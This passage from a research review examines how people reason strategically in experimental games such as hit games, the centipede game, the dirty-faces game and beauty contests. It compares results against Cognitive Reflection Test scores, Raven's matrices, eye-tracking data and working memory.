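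The centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or pass while the stakes grow, does not meet that requirement. Backward induction implies stopping at once, but in an early experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey only about 5 percent of players did so. Levitt and colleagues list several reasons why a player who can reason backwards might still pass, such as wanting the other player to do well, disliking leaving money on the table, or expecting the other player to be generous or careless. They also cite the economist Philip Reny's argument that once the first player has passed, the second player has seen a move that backward induction rules out, and so has less reason to expect the rest of the game to follow it.

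Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, examined some of these motives directly using two versions of a three-move centipede game. In one, the players' total payoff grew with every pass. In the other, the total stayed at 50 points, but the same beliefs about the other player justified passing. The participants, 120 University of Pittsburgh students, also predicted their opponents' choices. They chose the most profitable option given their own predictions more often when the total stayed constant. Wang attributes this to some players in the growing version caring about the size of the total as well as their own share.

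Chess players might be well suited to this game because they practise thinking ahead. Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field centipedes*, found that 69 percent of highly ranked players stopped immediately, compared with 7.5 percent of students. Every Grandmaster, the highest chess title, stopped immediately, as did 76 percent of International Masters, one title below. The study's data, which the course page *Are Chess Players More Rational than the Rest of the Population?* (2020) analyses, included 26 Grandmasters.

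Levitt and colleagues ran the same game at two American chess tournaments and got almost the opposite result. Only 3.9 percent of 102 first movers stopped at once, and none of the 16 Grandmasters among them did. Stopping at once therefore seems a poor measure of the ability to reason backwards, since all the Grandmasters in the other study did it.

It is not clear why the two studies differ so much. Levitt and colleagues' players also played two hit games with the same partner, but among the pairs who played the centipede game first, even fewer (1.9 percent) stopped at once. Levitt and colleagues point out that tournament players often cooperate, for example by agreeing to a draw or splitting the prize money. One Grandmaster told them that he would have stopped against an enemy but could trust a fellow player. That may explain why so many passed in America, but it doesn't explain why players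 at Spanish tournaments didn't. In the American sample, first movers who passed earned $44.85 on average, compared with the $4 they would have received for stopping.

The hit games are a more direct check. Fifteen of the 206 chess players made the right move at every opportunity in both races to 100. Ten of the fifteen moved first in the centipede game, and none stopped immediately. Over the whole game, the fifteen stopped at only 17 percent of their opportunities, about as rarely as the players who had shown no skill in the hit games. Players with intermediate skill stopped at 31 to 32 percent of theirs.

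Only four players stopped at the first move, which left little variation for skill to explain. But choices at the later moves show no steady relationship with skill either. Of the players who reached the last move, where stopping pays $128 and passing $64, 37 percent passed, including both of those who had played the hit games perfectly. Seeing that stopping pays more there takes no backward induction, so generosity or a wish to return a favour is a better explanation than a failure to reason.

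### Seven hit games

Grehl and Tutić used hit games to test whether people who are good at backward induction are also good at another kind of step-by-step reasoning. They recruited 269 people, nearly all students, at Leipzig University. After taking the CRT, each person played seven paid hit games against a computer program.

Participants won by reaching or passing a target, which ranged from 6 to 18. In some games they could add 1, 2 or 3, and in others only 2 or 3. Each participant began in a winning position but needed two to five correct choices to win. They knew that the program would exploit any mistake.

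On average, people won 2.58 of the seven games. They understood the rules, since only one person in one game missed a chance to win immediately. Most could also look one step further back and leave the program in a position from which it couldn't win. Beyond that, their choices were often little better than guesses.

To separate skill from luck, Grehl and Tutić credited a person with a given number of steps only if they had won every game that required that many steps or fewer. By this standard, 7 percent managed only one step, 87 percent managed two, 6 percent managed three, and nobody managed four.

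The three-step result could be too high or too low. A person who always handled the last two steps but guessed before that would have about an 8 percent chance (1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2) of winning all three of the three-step games, so luck alone could account for the 6 percent who passed. But two consecutive games had the same target, 11, and different permitted moves, so the right opening move was 3 in one and 2 in the other. People who won the earlier game were less likely to win the later one (a correlation of −0.35), probably because many reused the same opening. Some of them may have been able to reason three steps but too hasty to do it again.

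Response times support the idea that three steps was near the limit for many people. Those who thought for longer made better choices when a decision required three steps. Extra time made no difference at four or five steps, presumably because the problem was too hard, and little difference at two, because nearly everyone could solve those problems quickly.

CRT scores followed a similar pattern. People with higher scores won more hit games overall, but only because they did better in the simpler ones. Reflection may still help with hard problems, since no test can predict who will win if almost everyone is guessing.

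### The dirty-faces game

The other task was the dirty-faces game, in which players use each other's answers to work out whether their own face is dirty. Suppose Anne and Bob each have either a clean or a dirty face. Each can see only the other's face, and both hear that at least one of them is dirty. On every turn, they each secretly choose "dirty", "clean" or "don't know" for their own face, then see each other's answers.

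If Bob's face is clean, Anne knows immediately that hers is dirty. If Bob's is dirty, hers could be either, so she has to answer "don't know" and wait for his answer. If he also answers "don't know", he must have seen a dirty face, because if he had seen a clean one, he would have known that his own was dirty. Anne can then announce on the second turn that her face is dirty. If Bob answers "dirty" on the first turn instead, she knows that hers is clean.

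Each additional dirty face adds a step. If Anne sees two dirty faces, she has to consider what each of those players would conclude from the other's silence. Grehl and Tutić count the steps as the number of dirty faces a player sees plus one. In their version, groups of four to six players played with the letters X and O instead of dirty and clean faces. A correct answer earned a lottery ticket, which was worth more the earlier the player answered. A wrong answer earned nothing, while a player who never committed to an answer still had a 60 percent chance of winning the prize, so guessing was worse than not committing.

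Participants played both with each other and with a program designed to play perfectly and to treat them as perfect reasoners too. If doubts about other people's reasoning were making them play worse, they should have done better with the program.

| Steps required | Solved with the program | Solved with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 78% |
| 2 | 49% | 70% |
| 3 | 21% | 22% |
| 4 | 12% | 7% |

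After allowing for differences in difficulty, experience and thinking time, Grehl and Tutić found no significant difference between how players did with human and computer partners. The gap in the one-step games has a different explanation. A player who sees no dirty faces knows the answer at once, without relying on anyone else, but some answered "don't know" anyway, apparently to fool the others. Players don't seem to have tried this with computer partners. Of the 92 people in a position to be misled, 71 gave the wrong answer on the next turn.

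The table also mixes newcomers with people who had already practised in the other version. Among newcomers with a dirty face, 40 percent solved the two-step puzzles with either kind of partner. In the three-step puzzles, 11 percent succeeded with the program and 9 percent with people. Among newcomers with a clean face, 73 percent solved the two-step puzzles with people and 48 percent with the program, which is the opposite of what distrust would cause.

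This is good evidence that beliefs about partners' rationality did not limit most people in this puzzle, but such beliefs may still matter elsewhere. Few people could solve the harder puzzles even with a partner that never made mistakes, so distrust of human partners could not have lowered performance on them much. The analysis also leaves out most of the games with human partners in which another player's visible mistake made the puzzle impossible to solve. Grehl and Tutić suggest that the game may be too complex for beginners to think about their partners' rationality at all.

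Tutić and Grehl's later work (2017) supports this caution. They changed the hit game so that some players had to depend on others who might fail at backward induction. People played differently when they depended on others, and also when they received information about the others' skill.

### From one kind of reasoning to the other

Success in the hit games predicted success in the dirty-faces game. For each extra hit game a person had won, the odds that they would solve a given dirty-faces puzzle were about 24 percent higher. At that rate, a 40 percent chance would become about 45 percent. The link remained after Grehl and Tutić controlled for CRT score, sex and the time taken on the turn when the answer became available. CRT score was a separate predictor, and the odds were about 44 percent higher for each extra correct answer.

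Grehl and Tutić conclude that there may be a general ability to reason in repeated steps. The result is suggestive because the two tasks look different. In one, people add numbers to reach a target, and in the other, they draw conclusions from what people don't know, so a formula for one would be useless in the other. But people took both tests in the same session, and someone who was tired or uninterested would probably have done badly on both. Controlling for thinking time removes only part of that problem.

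The link is also between how well people do relative to others, not between fixed levels, because the same number of steps can be harder in one game than in another. Ninety-three percent of participants handled at least two steps in the hit games, but only 32 percent did so in the dirty-faces game with the program. Even within the dirty-faces game, puzzles with the same number of steps differed in difficulty. With the program, 32 percent of players with a clean face solved the three-step puzzles, compared with 11 percent of those with a dirty face. Players with a clean face get their clue when others announce that they are dirty, which is easier to notice than the continued silence that players with a dirty face rely on.

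### Hit 15 and the beauty contest

Economists do not usually use the dirty-faces game to measure levels. Carpenter and colleagues made a more direct comparison in an online survey of 422 students at Middlebury College, a selective American college, which included questions about Hit 15 and a beauty contest in which the target was half the average. Students who did better in Hit 15 tended to choose lower numbers in the beauty contest. The correlation of −0.15 was statistically significant, but success in one game accounted for only about 2 percent of the variation in the other.

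That is weaker evidence for separate abilities than it looks, because of how the survey measured backward induction. Instead of playing Hit 15, the students answered two questions about it, with no reward for being right. One asked how many chips they would add if they went first (three), and the other asked how many they would add if the opponent had started with two (one). Fifty-nine percent got the first question right and 37 percent the second. Since there were only three possible answers, the second figure is barely better than guessing. The first may also overstate the students' ability, because anyone who adds as many chips as possible will get it right.

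The two answers were barely related to each other either. About a quarter of students got both right, compared with the 22 percent expected if the answers were unrelated, so a score based on them must be very unreliable. If its reliability were 0.2 and that of a single beauty-contest guess were 0.4, a true correlation of 0.53 in size would shrink to 0.15. These reliabilities are only illustrative, but they show that the survey can't rule out a substantial shared ability.

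A low guess is also an imperfect sign of success in the beauty contest. Carpenter and colleagues therefore measured how close each guess came to the winning number, usually about 10, and compared that distance with students' CRT scores and self-reported college entrance exam scores.

| Group | Correct answers on Hit 15 | Average distance from the winning number |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest exam scores | 37% | 25.0 |
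| Highest exam scores | 53% | 8.8 |
| No CRT questions right | 37% | 22.4 |
| All three CRT questions right | 58% | 7.6 |

Both tests predicted performance in both games. The groups with the lowest test scores were close to guessing on Hit 15 and far from the winning number in the beauty contest. This pattern fits a general reasoning ability that helps in both games, even though performance in the two games was weakly correlated. It could also reflect attention, since a student who rushed through an online survey would probably do badly on the CRT and both games.

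### Playing the games for money

Carpenter and colleagues' laboratory experiment with 64 students fixed several of these problems. Participants had twelve minutes to solve as many of sixty Raven's puzzles as they could. They then played full games of Hit 5, Hit 10 and Hit 15 against a computer, earning $5 per win. The table compares students who solved at least 46 puzzles, the median, with those who solved fewer.

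| Game | All students | Lower Raven's scores | Higher Raven's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit 5 | 83% won | 70% | 97% |
| Hit 10 | 38% won | 24% | 52% |
| Hit 15 | 36% won | 21% | 51% |

Higher scorers won 0.85 more games on average, and their advantage was nearly the same in all three games. In Leipzig, by contrast, the CRT predicted success only in simple games. The studies differed in both the test used and the difficulty of the games for participants. Hit 15 requires four correct choices, which nobody in Leipzig managed reliably, but more than a third of the Middlebury students won it, so ability could still affect who won.

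Hit 15 was hardly more difficult than Hit 10, although it requires another step. Many students who had worked out the method in the shorter game could apparently apply it once more. If each additional step took much more memory or effort, we would expect a clearer drop in performance.

In the beauty contest, students chose a number from 0 to 20 and also recorded what they expected each of the 19 other players to choose. This makes it possible to measure how well they predicted others separately from how well they responded to their own predictions. Students with higher Raven's scores were better at both. On average, they expected others to choose 4.42, while lower scorers expected 5.81, and the true average was 3.64. The higher scorers' own choices were 0.59 away from the best response to their stated expectations, compared with nearly 2 for the lower scorers.

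The second difference most resembles backward induction, because responding to a stated expectation means working out a consequence. The beauty contest also requires predicting the other players correctly, which a hit game does not, so even perfectly reliable measures of the two games would probably not correlate perfectly.

### What players learn from experience

People can improve at hit games quickly. In *Experience and abstract reasoning in learning backward induction*, Gneezy and colleagues had 72 people play 20 rounds of a race to 15. Counting only positions from which the player could force a win, the error rate fell from 38 percent in the first round to nearly zero in the last.

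Players first learned to move to 11, then to 7 and finally to 3. Their thinking time shifted in the same order, as they thought longest about what to do from 11 in the first round, from 7 in the fourth and from 3 in the fifth. They worked out the solution from the end backwards, as the theory describes, but over several games instead of in their heads before the first move.

They carried some of this knowledge to a new game. Fifty-two went on to play a race to 17 with moves of 1 to 4, and they made fewer mistakes than in the original game. But only 20 played it without errors. Brosig-Koch, Heinrich and Helbach also report in *Exploring the capability to reason backwards* that few of those who had learned the winning strategy in the original game won the new one at the first attempt. Many had probably learned that 3, 7 and 11 were good numbers without learning how to find the good numbers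 in another game.

Dufwenberg, Sundaram and Butler's *Epiphany in the game of 21* (2010) examined whether playing an easy game could help people see that a harder one has a solution. Two players took turns adding 1 or 2 to a total, trying to reach 6 in the short game or 21 in the long one. In both games, the second player can always win by bringing the total to a multiple of three on each turn. According to *How and when we develop our strategic reasoning* (2021), a blog post that quotes the results, 42 people played the long game five times and then the short one five times, while 30 played them in the reverse order.

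In the first round of the long game, only 2 of the 20 second players who hadn't seen the short game played perfectly. Over all rounds, second players played the long game perfectly 37 percent of the time if they had started with the short game, and 21 percent if they had started with the long one. Playing the short game first made it easier to notice the multiples of three, but most people still didn't play the long game perfectly.

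The chess players in Levitt and colleagues' experiment also depended on noticing a pattern. In the race to 100, a pair solved the game at the first key total if one player reached that total and made no mistakes afterwards. This happened in 57.3 percent of pairs when the moves were 1 to 9 and the key totals were 10, 20, 30 and so on, but in only 12.6 percent when the moves were 1 to 10 and the key totals were 1, 12, 23 and so on. Both versions have the same logic, but a player in the easier one may aim for 10 just because it is a round number.

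Playing the easier race first helped pairs solve the harder one. Nearly 30 percent of pairs who did so had solved the harder race by its second key total, 12, about twice the share among pairs who hadn't played the easier race. Playing the harder race first slightly reduced success in the easier one. Playing the centipede game first also seemed to hurt performance. Only 5.9 percent of pairs who had already played it solved the harder race on the first move, compared with 20.2 percent of pairs who played the races first. Levitt and colleagues suggest that the centipede game led people to think about cooperation instead of looking for a solution.

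### Shared ability or learned tricks

These results suggest that a hit-game score is not a pure measure of how many steps a person can reason. A player can win a race to 100 by remembering one subtraction rule, while an equally capable player who hasn't noticed the rule may look unable to plan more than two moves ahead. Chess players have far more practice at thinking ahead than most people, yet many failed when the key totals were less obvious. Results in Grehl and Tutić's hit games were also only weakly related to each other. They examined six pairs of games in which the longer game contained the shorter one. Winning one game correlated with winning the other at 0.26 at most, and the correlation was slightly negative in two of the pairs.

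Tricks alone can't explain the whole pattern. Knowing the key totals of a hit game doesn't help with a Raven's puzzle or the dirty-faces game, but success in hit games was related to both. Brosig-Koch and colleagues cite a study by Burks and others of 1,000 trainee truck drivers, in which those who did better in Hit 15 also scored higher on Raven's matrices and a test of numerical skill. This makes it less likely that the link is peculiar to students at selective colleges. Carpenter and colleagues also found that having to remember a seven-digit number made people worse at hit games and at responding to their own expectations in the beauty contest, so the two games seem to draw on some of the same mental resources.

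The two explanations are compatible if general ability helps people discover the trick. Someone who is good at abstract problems may notice after one or two games that they should start from the end, while another person may need ten games or never notice. Their scores would differ widely in the first few rounds, then converge with practice. A first attempt at a hit game would then partly measure how quickly a person finds the method, while a score after twenty rounds would mostly measure whether they had found it. If the link with Raven's scores disappeared once everyone had learned the method, that would be strong evidence that ability mattered because it helped people discover it. If people with higher Raven's scores still did better in longer games, they would have to be better at carrying out the steps.

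An experiment by Brocas and Carrillo, which the same blog post describes, offers some evidence for discovery. Three players each chose one of three objects. Player 3 earned points for matching a feature of an object on display, player 2 for matching a feature of player 3's choice, and player 1 for matching a feature of player 2's choice. Everyone chose at the same time, but solving the game meant starting with player 3 and working back. Participants, who ranged from eight-year-olds to university students, played each role six times.

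Brocas and Carrillo found that almost everyone either solved only player 3's problem, which doesn't involve anyone else, or solved all three. If people differed mainly in how many steps they could manage, many should have succeeded as player 2 but failed as player 1, and almost nobody did. Performance improved until about the age of 12 and then levelled off among schoolchildren, but some very young children solved everything and some young adults could not manage even two steps. Because the game has only three players, it can't show whether those who solved it would have reached a limit with more players.

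## What the Cognitive Reflection Test predicts in games

In Brocas and Carrillo's experiment, some people solved only the problem that involved nobody else. They may have been unable to reason further, or they may never have considered what the other players would choose. The CRT might help distinguish these two groups, because Frederick designed it to show whether someone stops at the first answer that comes to mind. But researchers disagree about what the test measures, and how well it can separate the groups depends on that.

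### Reflection or numerical skill

To solve the bat-and-ball problem, a person has to doubt the answer of 10 cents and then do the algebra correctly. Frederick emphasises the doubt, but someone can also fail through poor algebra. Critics therefore see the CRT as mostly a short test of numerical skill.

CRT scores correlate moderately with intelligence scores, but they predict errors on classic reasoning problems even after researchers account for intelligence and working memory. This is probably because intelligence tests measure how well people think when they try, while the CRT also measures whether they try when an easy answer is available. Zonca, Coricelli and Polonio (2020), in *Gaze patterns disclose the link between cognitive reflection and sophistication in strategic interaction*, cite research that connects low CRT scores with "miserly" thinking, or using as little mental effort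 as possible.

Response times give some support to this view. Jimenez, Rodriguez-Lara and colleagues (2017), in *Thinking fast, thinking badly*, found that people gave wrong answers to the CRT more quickly than correct ones. Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, found that imposing a delay increased deliberation and time pressure reduced it. But calculation also takes time, so neither result rules out numerical skill as the explanation. In other data, the time people took was only weakly related to whether they were right.

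More people solve Frederick's banana-and-bagel problem than the bat-and-ball problem, though both need the same algebra. The banana-and-bagel problem has no tempting wrong answer. This is better evidence that numerical skill can't be the whole explanation, though it must be part of it, since both problems require some arithmetic. *Correlations of cognitive reflection with judgments and choices* (Campitelli and Labollita, 2010) proposes that reflection is a broader disposition than Frederick suggested, relates it to open-minded thinking, and argues that its effects depend on what a person already knows.

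In a beauty contest, players have to take two-thirds of a number several times over, so good arithmetic could help them even if they are no more reflective than others. In games that need little calculation, a link between CRT scores and play is therefore stronger evidence that reflection matters.

### The CRT in beauty contests

Brañas-Garza and others (2012) compared the CRT with Raven's matrices among 191 people who played six different one-shot beauty contests. According to *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, people with higher CRT scores made choices that implied more steps of reasoning, while Raven's scores did not predict their choices. The Raven's result is surprising because that test is longer than the CRT and measures abstract reasoning, which ought to help a player reason through more steps.

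In *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times*, Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier gave 128 students in Cologne a seven-question CRT, made up of Frederick's three questions and four others. Students who got at least four right played the beauty contest 0.66 levels higher than the rest, after controlling for sex, general speed and dislike of uncertainty about other people's choices. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 1.1 levels, so the effect could be small or substantial.

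The CRT predicted how many steps of reasoning students took, but not how well they judged where to stop. Taking more steps did not always bring a guess closer to the target. The target was 27, 28, 29 or 32, depending on the session, and a level-1 guess of 33 was closer than a level-2 guess of 22 in every session except the one with a target of 27.

Alós-Ferrer and Buckenmaier also recorded how long students took to choose. Among high scorers, each extra level was associated with almost six more seconds. Among low scorers, the increase was just over one second and not distinguishable from zero. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant (p < 0.1), but it suggests that some low scorers picked low numbers without reasoning their way to them.

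*Who knows it is a game?* (Fehr and Huck, 2016) introduces the idea of "strategic awareness" to explain what low scorers are doing. Strategic awareness means realising that one is playing a game and so has to form beliefs about what others will do. Fehr and Huck distinguish it from understanding the rules and from being rational. For example, someone can know how the winner of a beauty contest is decided and still pick a number as if it were a lottery.

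In their beauty contest, people below a certain CRT score chose numbers from the whole range, and their choices did not depend on how able they thought the others were. People above that score avoided numbers over 50. With p = 2/3, a number over 50 makes sense only for a player who expects the average to be above 75, so avoiding such numbers is a minimal sign that a player has thought about the others.

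If this account is right, the CRT mainly separates people who reason about others from people who don't, and is a weaker measure of how many steps of reasoning the first group takes. A correlation between CRT scores and levels would then depend on how many people in the sample fall below the threshold. This fits Fragiadakis and colleagues' suggestion that the stable characteristic is whether a person reasons strategically at all.

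In *Cognitive reflection in experimental anchored guessing games*, Ballester, Rodriguez-Moral and Vorsatz (2024) give more weight to the number of reasoning steps than to the starting point in explaining why high CRT scorers get closer to the equilibrium. Either can bring a player closer, so high scorers might look sophisticated only because they start from a better guess about what unreflective players will do.

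Ballester and colleagues separated these possibilities in a related family of guessing games. People with higher CRT scores played closer to the equilibrium because they took more steps of reasoning, and there was no clear evidence that they had a better starting point. The extra steps are hard to explain by strategic awareness alone, since awareness would not make a player take more of them. The gap between high and low scorers also changed with experience. The two findings are compatible if people with very low scores never start to reason about others, while higher scores go with longer reasoning among those who do.

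### Where players look

Zonca and colleagues studied how high and low scorers make decisions in games that need very little arithmetic. In their first experiment, 48 students at the University of Trento played 32 matrix games without feedback. Each player had two options. In half of the games, the student had an option that paid more whatever the other player did. In the rest, which were harder, only the other player had such an option. The invented payoffs below show one of these harder games, with the student's payoff first in each cell.

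| | Other player chooses left | Other player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Student chooses top | 8, 3 | 2, 6 |
| Student chooses bottom | 3, 4 | 5, 7 |

Whichever row the student picks, the other player earns more by choosing the right column. A student who notices this should choose the bottom row, which then pays 5 instead of 2. A student who looks only at their own payoffs chooses the top row, because it pays 5 on average and the bottom row pays 4. Top is the level-1 choice, and bottom is both the level-2 choice and the equilibrium choice.

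Students chose the equilibrium 85 percent of the time when they had the dominant option, but only 56 percent of the time when the other player had it. CRT scores correlated at 0.33 with equilibrium choices in these harder games. They had almost no relationship with choices in the easier games, but few students made many mistakes there, so a weak relationship would have been hard to detect.

An eye tracker recorded each movement of a student's gaze from one payoff to another. Zonca and colleagues sorted the useful movements into five types, according to which payoffs they connected. One type, movements between the other player's payoffs from the same option (such as the 3 and the 4 in the left-hand column), was closely related to both CRT scores and choices. A person needs this comparison to judge the option's average payoff to the other player, which is what a level-1 opponent would base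 their choice on.

Students with higher CRT scores made proportionally more of these movements (a correlation of 0.46), and students who made more of them chose the equilibrium more often. Those who got no CRT questions right kept looking mainly at their own payoffs until they chose, while those who got all three right looked first at their own payoffs, then at the other player's, and then at their own again. This order fits predicting the other player's choice and then looking for the best reply.

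CRT scores were linked to gaze just as strongly in the easier games, where the best choice didn't depend on the other player's payoffs. High scorers therefore seem to have checked the other player's position out of habit, not just because they were better at recognizing when it was necessary. This is some of the best evidence that the test reflects how people approach a problem as well as their skill at solving it.

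In the second experiment, 48 new students played fourteen games with three options per player. Students rarely found the equilibrium in these games, so Zonca and colleagues looked at level-2 choices instead. CRT scores correlated at 0.41 with level-2 choices and at 0.37 with the same type of eye movement. The next table shows the average number of reasoning steps, estimated with Camerer and colleagues' cognitive-hierarchy model, for students with each CRT score.

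| Correct CRT answers | Average steps, two options | Average steps, three options |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 2.26 | 1.54 |

The average number of steps does not rise steadily with the number of correct answers. In both experiments, students with two correct answers took fewer steps on average than those with one, although the groups are small enough for this to be chance. In the games with three options, the largest gap is between students with no correct answers and everyone else, as expected from Fehr and Huck's threshold. In the games with two options, students with three correct answers also differ noticeably from the rest.

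High scorers' choices also earned more against the other students in the first experiment, but not significantly more in the second. Zonca and colleagues point out that the level-2 choice is a good reply to most opponents when there are two options, but with three it is a poor reply to opponents who play at level 2 or choose at random.

### How much the eye movements explain

Zonca and colleagues estimate that eye movements accounted for 58 percent of the link between CRT scores and strategic choices in their first experiment and 68 percent in their second. CRT scores had no significant effect of their own once eye movements were included in the analysis, and the researchers conclude that eye movements account for the whole link. But the remainder might be a real effect of CRT scores that does not depend on eye movements. In the first experiment, it would be a standardised effect of about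 0.14, which a sample of 48 could hardly detect.

The experiments also don't show that looking at the other player's payoffs makes people reason better. Someone who has already decided to predict the other player will look at those payoffs because of that decision. To test whether looking itself matters, researchers would have to direct people's attention, for example by showing the other player's payoffs first, and see whether low scorers' choices improve. Zonca and colleagues cite their earlier finding that level-1 players can change both where they look and what they choose after seeing other ways of making the decision. This suggests that many low scorers could play at a higher level if prompted.

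In the first experiment, students also took a time-limited Raven's test, forward and backward digit-span tests and an n-back test. Zonca and colleagues analyzed these measures together with the CRT and removed those that did not help predict equilibrium choices, which left only the CRT. Raven's and digit-span scores did not predict the eye movements either.

This is weaker evidence than it may appear that reflection matters and intelligence doesn't. The confidence interval for the CRT's correlation of 0.33 runs from about 0.05 to 0.56. If Raven's scores had a true correlation of 0.25 with equilibrium choices, an experiment with 48 people would fail to detect it about 60 percent of the time, even without other tests in the analysis. Finding a significant result for one test but not the other also doesn't establish that the tests differ in predictive power. The second experiment can't compare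 them, because Zonca and colleagues considered the matter settled and gave those students only the CRT.

### A game in which Raven's scores predict better

Hanaki, Jacquemet and colleagues (2016), in *Fluid Intelligence and Cognitive Reflection in a Strategic Environment*, reached the opposite conclusion with a larger sample, 200 people in Paris. In their games, player A chose between taking a safe payoff and relying on player B, who chose left or right at the same time. Payoffs are in euros, with player A's first.

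| Outcome | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 8.50, 3.00 | 9.75, 8.50 |
| A relies on B, and B chooses left | 6.50, 4.75 | 3.00, 8.50 |
| A relies on B, and B chooses right | 10.00, 5.00 | 10.00, 10.00 |

Player B's choice makes a difference only if player A relies on B instead of playing safe, and B then earns more by choosing right. B should therefore choose right, and a player A who expects this should rely on B. In one condition, 120 people played ten rounds, with a new partner in each round. In the other, 80 people played as A with a computer program and were told in bold type in the instructions that it would choose right in every round.

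Participants then took the three-question CRT and had ten minutes for sixteen Raven's puzzles. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much each score changed the chance of the predicted choice when Hanaki and colleagues included both tests in the analysis.

| Choice | At least one CRT answer right | Each extra Raven's puzzle solved |
|---|---|---|
| B chooses right | 4.6 (p = 0.25) | 2.9 (p = 0.014) |
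| A relies on the program | Close to zero | 4.3 (p ≤ 0.001) |
| A relies on another person | Not significant (p = 0.23) | Not significant (p = 0.55) |

A difference of one standard deviation on the Raven's test, about three puzzles, corresponds to 9 percentage points for player B and 13 for player A with the program. When Hanaki and colleagues left out the Raven's scores, people with at least one correct CRT answer were 11 percentage points more likely to choose right as player B, but this difference was only marginally significant. The CRT's predictive power therefore came partly from ability that the Raven's test measured better.

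Neither test predicted what player A did with a human partner. Hanaki and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about player B, and the payoffs show why ability might not help. In game 2, relying on B gains €0.25 if B chooses right and loses €6.75 otherwise, so it is worthwhile only if B chooses right more than 96 percent of the time. B did so 92 percent of the time, so relying on B earned €9.44 on average, less than the safe €9.75. In game 1, where B chose right 81 percent of the time, relying on B earned €9.35 on average, compared with €8.50 for playing safe. A good reasoner with accurate beliefs about B would therefore have played safe in game 2 and relied on B in game 1.

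The most able participants did respond to the uncertainty about a human partner. In the top third on the Raven's test, the share who relied on their partner was 43 percentage points higher among those playing with the program than among those playing with a person. The difference was 16 points in the middle third and close to zero in the bottom third. A test of ability may fail to predict choices against people because able players adjust to partners they don't trust, just as a player's expressed level can differ from their capacity.

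### Why the results conflict

Hanaki and colleagues suggest that their games required a different kind of mental effort from the beauty contest, and a comparison with the Trento experiments supports this. In Trento, the CRT predicted choices only when students had to work out what the other player would do from that player's payoffs. It made no difference in the easier Trento games or for player B in Paris, where participants could ignore the other player's payoffs. Participants who played with the program didn't need to predict its choices, because the instructions described what it would do. Player A's choice with a human partner was the Paris task most like the harder Trento games, but the risk in game 2 could have hidden any effect. The two studies therefore disagree less about the CRT than their conclusions suggest.

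The same explanation fits the rest of the Cologne experiment. The students who played the beauty contest also played eight 11–20 games, and their CRT scores did not predict their levels. In four of these games, the estimated difference between high and low scorers was −0.04 levels (confidence interval about −0.6 to 0.5). In the other four, where every amount except 20 was the same, it was 0.21 (about −0.6 to 1.0). The bonus in an 11–20 game explicitly depends on the other player's choice, so even an unreflective player is likely to think about that choice. Georganas and colleagues' undercutting games have the same feature, and CRT scores did not predict levels there either.

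Reflection still seems to have affected how the Cologne students chose in the ordinary 11–20 games. Higher levels were associated with longer thinking times among high CRT scorers but not among low scorers, a statistically significant difference. This explanation can't easily account for the CRT also predicting success in hit games, where a player in a winning position doesn't need to think about the opponent.

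Another possibility is that the CRT predicts play only when a game has a tempting wrong answer, as the test's own questions do. The harder Trento games have one, because the row with the higher average looks better until the student considers the other player. The Paris games with the program are a good test of this idea. In game 2, the safe €9.75 is tempting but wrong, because relying on the program is certain to pay €10. About 30 percent of choices were safe, but CRT scores did not predict who made them. That counts against the explanation, though some people may not have cared about a difference of 25 cents. The 11–20 games are less informative, because taking a certain 20 can be a sensible way to avoid risk.

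The CRT may also have failed to predict choices in Paris because it measured reflection badly. Hanaki and colleagues told participants to answer all three questions within 30 seconds, although they accepted later answers. Given Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin's results, the time limit probably made the test measure speed more and willingness to reflect less. Seventy percent of participants answered every question wrong, compared with a third of Frederick's respondents, and the analysis only separated these participants from everyone else. When two overlapping tests are used to predict the same choices, the analysis tends to attribute their shared predictive power to the more precise one, and a score from sixteen puzzles is likely to be more precise than a single yes-or-no score.

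But low scores can't be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Brañas-Garza and others, 67 percent of participants got no CRT questions right and only 1 percent got them all right, yet CRT scores predicted their choices and Raven's test scores didn't. A short scale doesn't explain the Cologne results either, because the same seven questions predicted levels in the beauty contest but not in the 11–20 games.

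Familiarity with the questions is a less likely cause. The bat-and-ball problem is now famous, and someone who remembers the answer can score well without reflecting. Two-thirds of the Paris participants had taken part in economics experiments before, and Hanaki and colleagues only replaced the bat and ball with a notebook and a pencil. But if many participants had known the answers, scores would have been high, and they were unusually low. Familiarity could be a greater problem in samples with many perfect scores, where it would make the CRT look less useful than it is.

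The kind of game therefore explains more of the conflict than the CRT's faults do, but the comparison is between different people, instructions and scoring methods. A better study would give the same people a longer CRT with unfamiliar questions, a full Raven's test and both kinds of Trento game, with a program as the other player. Participants would be told that the program always chooses its dominant option, but not which option that is. They would then have to work out its choice, but wouldn't have to consider whether it might make a mistake. The study would need several hundred participants to test whether the CRT predicts their choices better than the Raven's test does.

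## Working memory and fluid intelligence

Someone who decides to reason about the other players must also keep track of that reasoning. Each further step nests one more choice inside another, so people with more working memory should be able to reason through more steps.

The memory needed for each step of reasoning depends on how a person reasons. In the level-k model, a player needs to remember only the latest guess they have worked out. In the beauty contest with p = 2/3, for example, someone who has reached the level-2 guess of 22.2 can forget the level-1 guess of 33.3. In Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy model, a player who takes four steps has to remember the choices at all four lower steps and the share of people at each. Limited memory should therefore hold back cognitive hierarchy players much more than level-k players.

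### Memory scores and play

Economists usually explain differences in play by differences in what people believe about each other. Devetag and Warglien (2003), in *Games and Phone Numbers*, argue that people also differ in how much information they can process, which they measure by short-term memory. They compared memory scores with play in games that require backward induction or the repeated elimination of bad options. Among 67 participants, digit span and the number of best responses to a computer that played the equilibrium had a Kendall's tau of 0.25. This means that, leaving ties aside, the person with the longer digit span made more best responses in about five of every eight pairs of participants.

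That is a moderate link, but digit span did not predict levels among the 116 students in Ohio or equilibrium choices among the 48 in Trento. The Ohio students played against each other, so their beliefs about their opponents may have hidden a link with memory, and the guessing games there also measured levels poorly. The Trento sample was small.

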